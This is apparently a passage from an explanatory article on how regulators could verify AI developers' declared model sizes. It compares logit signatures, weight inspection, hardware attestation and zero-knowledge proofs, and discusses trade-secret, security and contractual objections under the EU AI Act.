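Step 4 is the hardest part of the audit. Finlayson and colleagues propose using the ellipse signature the way cryptographers use message authentication codes. With these codes, the sender and the checker share a secret key. The sender uses it to attach a tag to each message, and the checker recomputes the tag to confirm that the message is genuine. In their proposal, the ellipse is the key, and the position of each log-probability vector on the ellipse is the tag.

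One hypothetical law would oblige providers to share their ellipses with a trusted third party. If a user sued over a harmful reply and the provider denied having produced it, the third party could judge whether the user or the provider was probably right. It would need only the model's final layer to do this.

In that lawsuit, the user has a motive to forge the signature but doesn't have the key, whereas in a size audit the provider has both. A provider that wanted to serve a smaller model could therefore forge the signature, just as a dishonest host can with an open model.

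An auditor dealing with such a provider has to compare text sampled from the public service with text sampled from the registered copy. These comparisons have to continue after the audit, because the provider could switch models once it ends.

The signature is hard to use in practice because it requires access to log probabilities. In 2025, Finlayson and colleagues found that OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that still offered this access, and only for a handful of models. A regulator that wanted to use signatures would have to require a verification mode that returns log probabilities for at least d tokens.

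### Weights, chips and proofs

An auditor with access to the logits might as well ask to inspect the weights. A short program can read the dimensions of every matrix in the file and calculate the exact parameter count without anyone copying the weights. No output test measures depth or the number of experts nearly as well. But the file might not be the one that customers use, so inspection solves the measurement problem but not the problem in step 4.

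Hardware attestation addresses that problem. Some chips contain a secret key from the manufacturer, which they can use to sign a statement containing the hash of the program and weights they load. If the hash matches the one from the declaration, the checker knows that this machine is running the registered model. The checker has to trust the manufacturer and the chip's resistance to tampering. It also has to confirm that customers' queries reach the attested machines, because a provider could keep a few such machines for inspection and answer most customers from others.

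A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of trust in the chip. The developer publishes a commitment, a code that ties the developer to one set of weights without revealing them. The developer can then send a reply with a proof that those weights produced the reply from the given prompt. Finlayson and colleagues cite the example of zkLLM, a 2024 system by Sun and colleagues. They say it gives much stronger guarantees than a signature but makes running the model take much more computation.

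Random checks could reduce the number of proofs needed. The provider would commit to each reply when sending it, and the auditor would later pick a few at random and require the provider to produce proofs for them. If a substitute model produced 10% of replies, a random sample of 50 would have a 99.5% chance (1 − 0.9⁵⁰) of including at least one of them.

Like the rank test, such proofs are better at catching understated sizes than overstated ones. The provider can't fit a 120-billion-parameter computation into a proof for a 70-billion-parameter model. But it could add 50 billion parameters set to zero to a 70-billion-parameter model and truthfully prove that the larger model produced the reply. Someone would have to inspect the weights to find the padding.

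| Check | Main cost | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public outputs | From a few dollars to several hundred thousand | A rough size or a bound | Most architectural details |
| Confidential logits | Legal access, then about 9,000 short queries | The width, if the outputs are unaltered | Depth, experts and the model customers get |
| Inspection of weights | Legal access and a secure site | The exact parameter count of a file | Whether the service uses that file |
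| Hardware attestation | Suitable chips and software on every server | Which weights a machine is running | Whether every query goes to such a machine |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Much more computation per proven reply | Which weights produced a reply | Replies outside the sample, and padding |

An auditor could combine weight inspection with one of the last two checks. Output tests would then be most useful to people without legal access and to regulators deciding which declarations to examine first. Regulators may also get tips from employees who know the true number, and one credible tip could settle more than months of measurement. Verdict mentions a whistleblower tool that the EU introduced along with enforcement.

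### Trade secrets and security

Developers may object that an audit exposes trade secrets. The AI Office can already obtain the exact parameter count, so an audit would add the logits and finer details of the architecture. The Commission's regulation binds its experts to confidentiality and requires the Commission to assess their security arrangements before appointing them. Finlayson and colleagues argue that output-based audits can work without exposing the weights. These safeguards lower the risk of a leak but can't undo one, and a rival would learn more from a declared architecture than from a size band.

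The security objection is stronger. Nine thousand complete logit vectors are enough to reconstruct a model's output matrix up to an unknown d × d matrix, and an attacker can use complete outputs to train a copy of the model. But software inside a secure environment could compute the singular values, export only those and delete the logits, so the auditor wouldn't need to take the logits away.

Switching off logs also deprives the provider of a record of what a dishonest auditor did. The regulation allows it only to the extent necessary for the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. As a compromise, the Commission could keep the logs and release them if the provider later had evidence of misuse.

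### Contracts that forbid reverse engineering

Terms of service often forbid customers from reverse-engineering a model, and measuring its width could well count. The group that measured five OpenAI models in 2024 avoided the question by asking permission. A tester who needs permission from the company being tested is in a weak position, particularly if the company may not like the result.

EU law only partly protects outside testers. The Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 treats it as lawful to discover a secret by observing, studying or testing a publicly available product. But its preamble allows contracts to exclude reverse engineering, so a customer who has accepted such terms may still be in breach of contract. It is unclear how a court would apply this to a model that people can query but never possess.

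The Commission's access to a model doesn't depend on a customer's contract. Its regulation requires providers to keep that access free of "technical or other constraints" that would materially impede an evaluation, which plausibly covers contractual terms. Independent researchers have no equivalent right under it. Legislators who want them to check size claims could add an exception for good-faith testing, with conditions such as advance notice to the AI Office and a delay before publication.

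### Parameter count and risk

A more basic objection is that parameter count is a poor measure of danger, so a regulator who relied on it alone would monitor some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. Developers keep finding ways to get better performance from models of the same size, so a small recent model can be more capable than a large old one. A mixture-of-experts model can have a trillion parameters and still need little training compute.

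The AI Act considers more than size. It presumes systemic risk above a compute threshold, and the European Commission says it can change that threshold or add others as technology develops. But compute is also only a proxy for what a model can do, so the objection to relying on size applies to the threshold too, though with less force.

The accuracy of a declared size can matter for enforcement even if the size itself doesn't. Regulators have to trust much of a developer's documentation, including the amount of training data and the reasons for design choices. Parameter count is one of the few entries they can check against the model itself. If a developer gave a false count to stay below a threshold, regulators would have good reason to doubt its other answers.
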